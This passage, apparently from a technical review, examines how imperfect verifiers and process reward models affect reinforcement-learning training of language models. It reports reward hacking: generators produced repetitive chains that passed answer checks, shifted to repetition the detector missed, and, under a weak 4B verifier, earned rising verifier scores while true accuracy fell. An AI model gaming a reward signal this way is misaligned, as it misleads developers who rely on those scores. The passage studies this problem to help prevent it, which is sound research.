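The combination did best with all three generators. Nearly all of the gain behind the most striking figure, 53.3%, came from one benchmark, the 2023 AMC, where accuracy rose from 60.0% with PRM scores alone to 82.5%. On the other four benchmarks, the same generator gained only 0.6 points. The other two generators gained about 2.5 points on those four, which is a more believable estimate of the benefit.

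The answer checks also kept training stable at the original settings. PRM scores were still useful, because runs that used them needed only about 30% as many training steps to match the MATH-500 accuracy of runs that used answer checks alone.

Even this combination can fail. When the researchers doubled the weight of the PRM scores for Qwen2.5-7B, training collapsed at step 365, a few steps after the first long, repetitive chains with correct final answers appeared. The answer check had passed those chains, and the PRM's training data contained nothing like them. Giving no reward to repetitive chains hardly helped, because the generator began producing forms of repetition that the detector missed.

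### Retraining the verifier on new errors

If a generator keeps producing new kinds of errors that a verifier scores highly, developers can label those errors and retrain the verifier. Cheng and colleagues call this alternating training essential but did not test it. The closest evidence comes from Juneja and colleagues, whose adversarial training modestly improved selection.

Retraining can also make a verifier forget. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, consider tasks where a good answer must meet two conditions and a verifier checks only the first. As the generator masters that condition, nearly all the remaining failures come from the second. Let $q$ be the share of failures that already meet the first condition. A perfect verifier of the first condition then ranks a successful answer above a failed one with probability

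$$1 - \frac{q}{2}$$

counting ties as half. On GSM8K the first condition was that the answer appear in a required format. Training the generator raised $q$ from 16% to 96%, so a perfect format checker would have dropped from 0.92 to 0.52, barely better than guessing, without making a single mistake. A developer who saw only the falling figure might conclude that the verifier needed retraining.

The researchers tested this on another task, where language models designed programs for processing heart recordings and small verifiers judged whether each design fitted the device's limits. The original verifiers ranked designs from the untrained generators perfectly, scoring 1.000. After retraining on the trained generators' output, labelled by overall success, they scored between 0.519 and 0.908 on designs from the untrained generators. Labelling designs by whether they fitted the device's limits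 helped in most cases, but one verifier still fell to 0.765 because the new data contained so few violations. Adding old failures back to the data restored the score to 1.000 every time.

These verifiers were small classifiers, and nobody has repeated the experiment with a verifier based on a large language model. Still, a developer who retrains on the current generator's errors can, with little effort, keep earlier errors in the training set as a precaution, as Juneja and colleagues did.

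### When noise in the rewards does little harm

Reinforcement learning can also tolerate many verifier errors. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs, with unit tests as the verifier. For each group of programs, with probability $p$, they reversed every pass and fail result. Without this noise, the average score on the real tests was 0.890. The score stayed within 1 percentage point of that at the tested values of $p$ up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%, but dropped substantially at 40%.

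The mathematics explains much of this. Reversing all the results in a group turns its advantages $A$ into $-A$, so the average advantage is

$$\mathbb{E}[A'] = (1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A$$

At 20% noise, eight groups in ten push the generator in the right direction and two push it the opposite way, which leaves 60% of the original push, and the push disappears only at 50% noise. This calculation ignores the limits that training algorithms place on each update. The measurements are also less precise than the headline result makes them appear, since the 95% interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

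Noise that affected individual programs or tests lowered scores more than noise that reversed a whole group. At a rate of 10%, the best scores for the first two kinds were 0.864 and 0.854, each from only two runs, compared with 0.891 for whole-group noise and 0.900 for no noise. Errors within a group can change which program looks best, whereas the next clean group at least undoes a whole-group reversal.

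All of this noise was random, and the program redrew it each time the generator was given a problem. A trick that earned an undeserved reward once would probably fail the next time, so the generator had nothing to learn from it. A learned verifier, by contrast, makes the same mistake whenever it scores the same kind of chain. Plesner and colleagues state that their controlled experiments do not model such persistent blind spots.

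Two other training runs replaced the unit tests with a language model, which read the generator's code and predicted which tests it would pass. With a 30B verifier, the generator's best score was 0.871, close to the result with real tests. With a 4B verifier, its best score was 0.704, and it fell to 0.652 by the end while the scores the verifier gave it rose. Both verifiers recognised more than 90% of the correct results, but the 4B model approved more of the incorrect ones.
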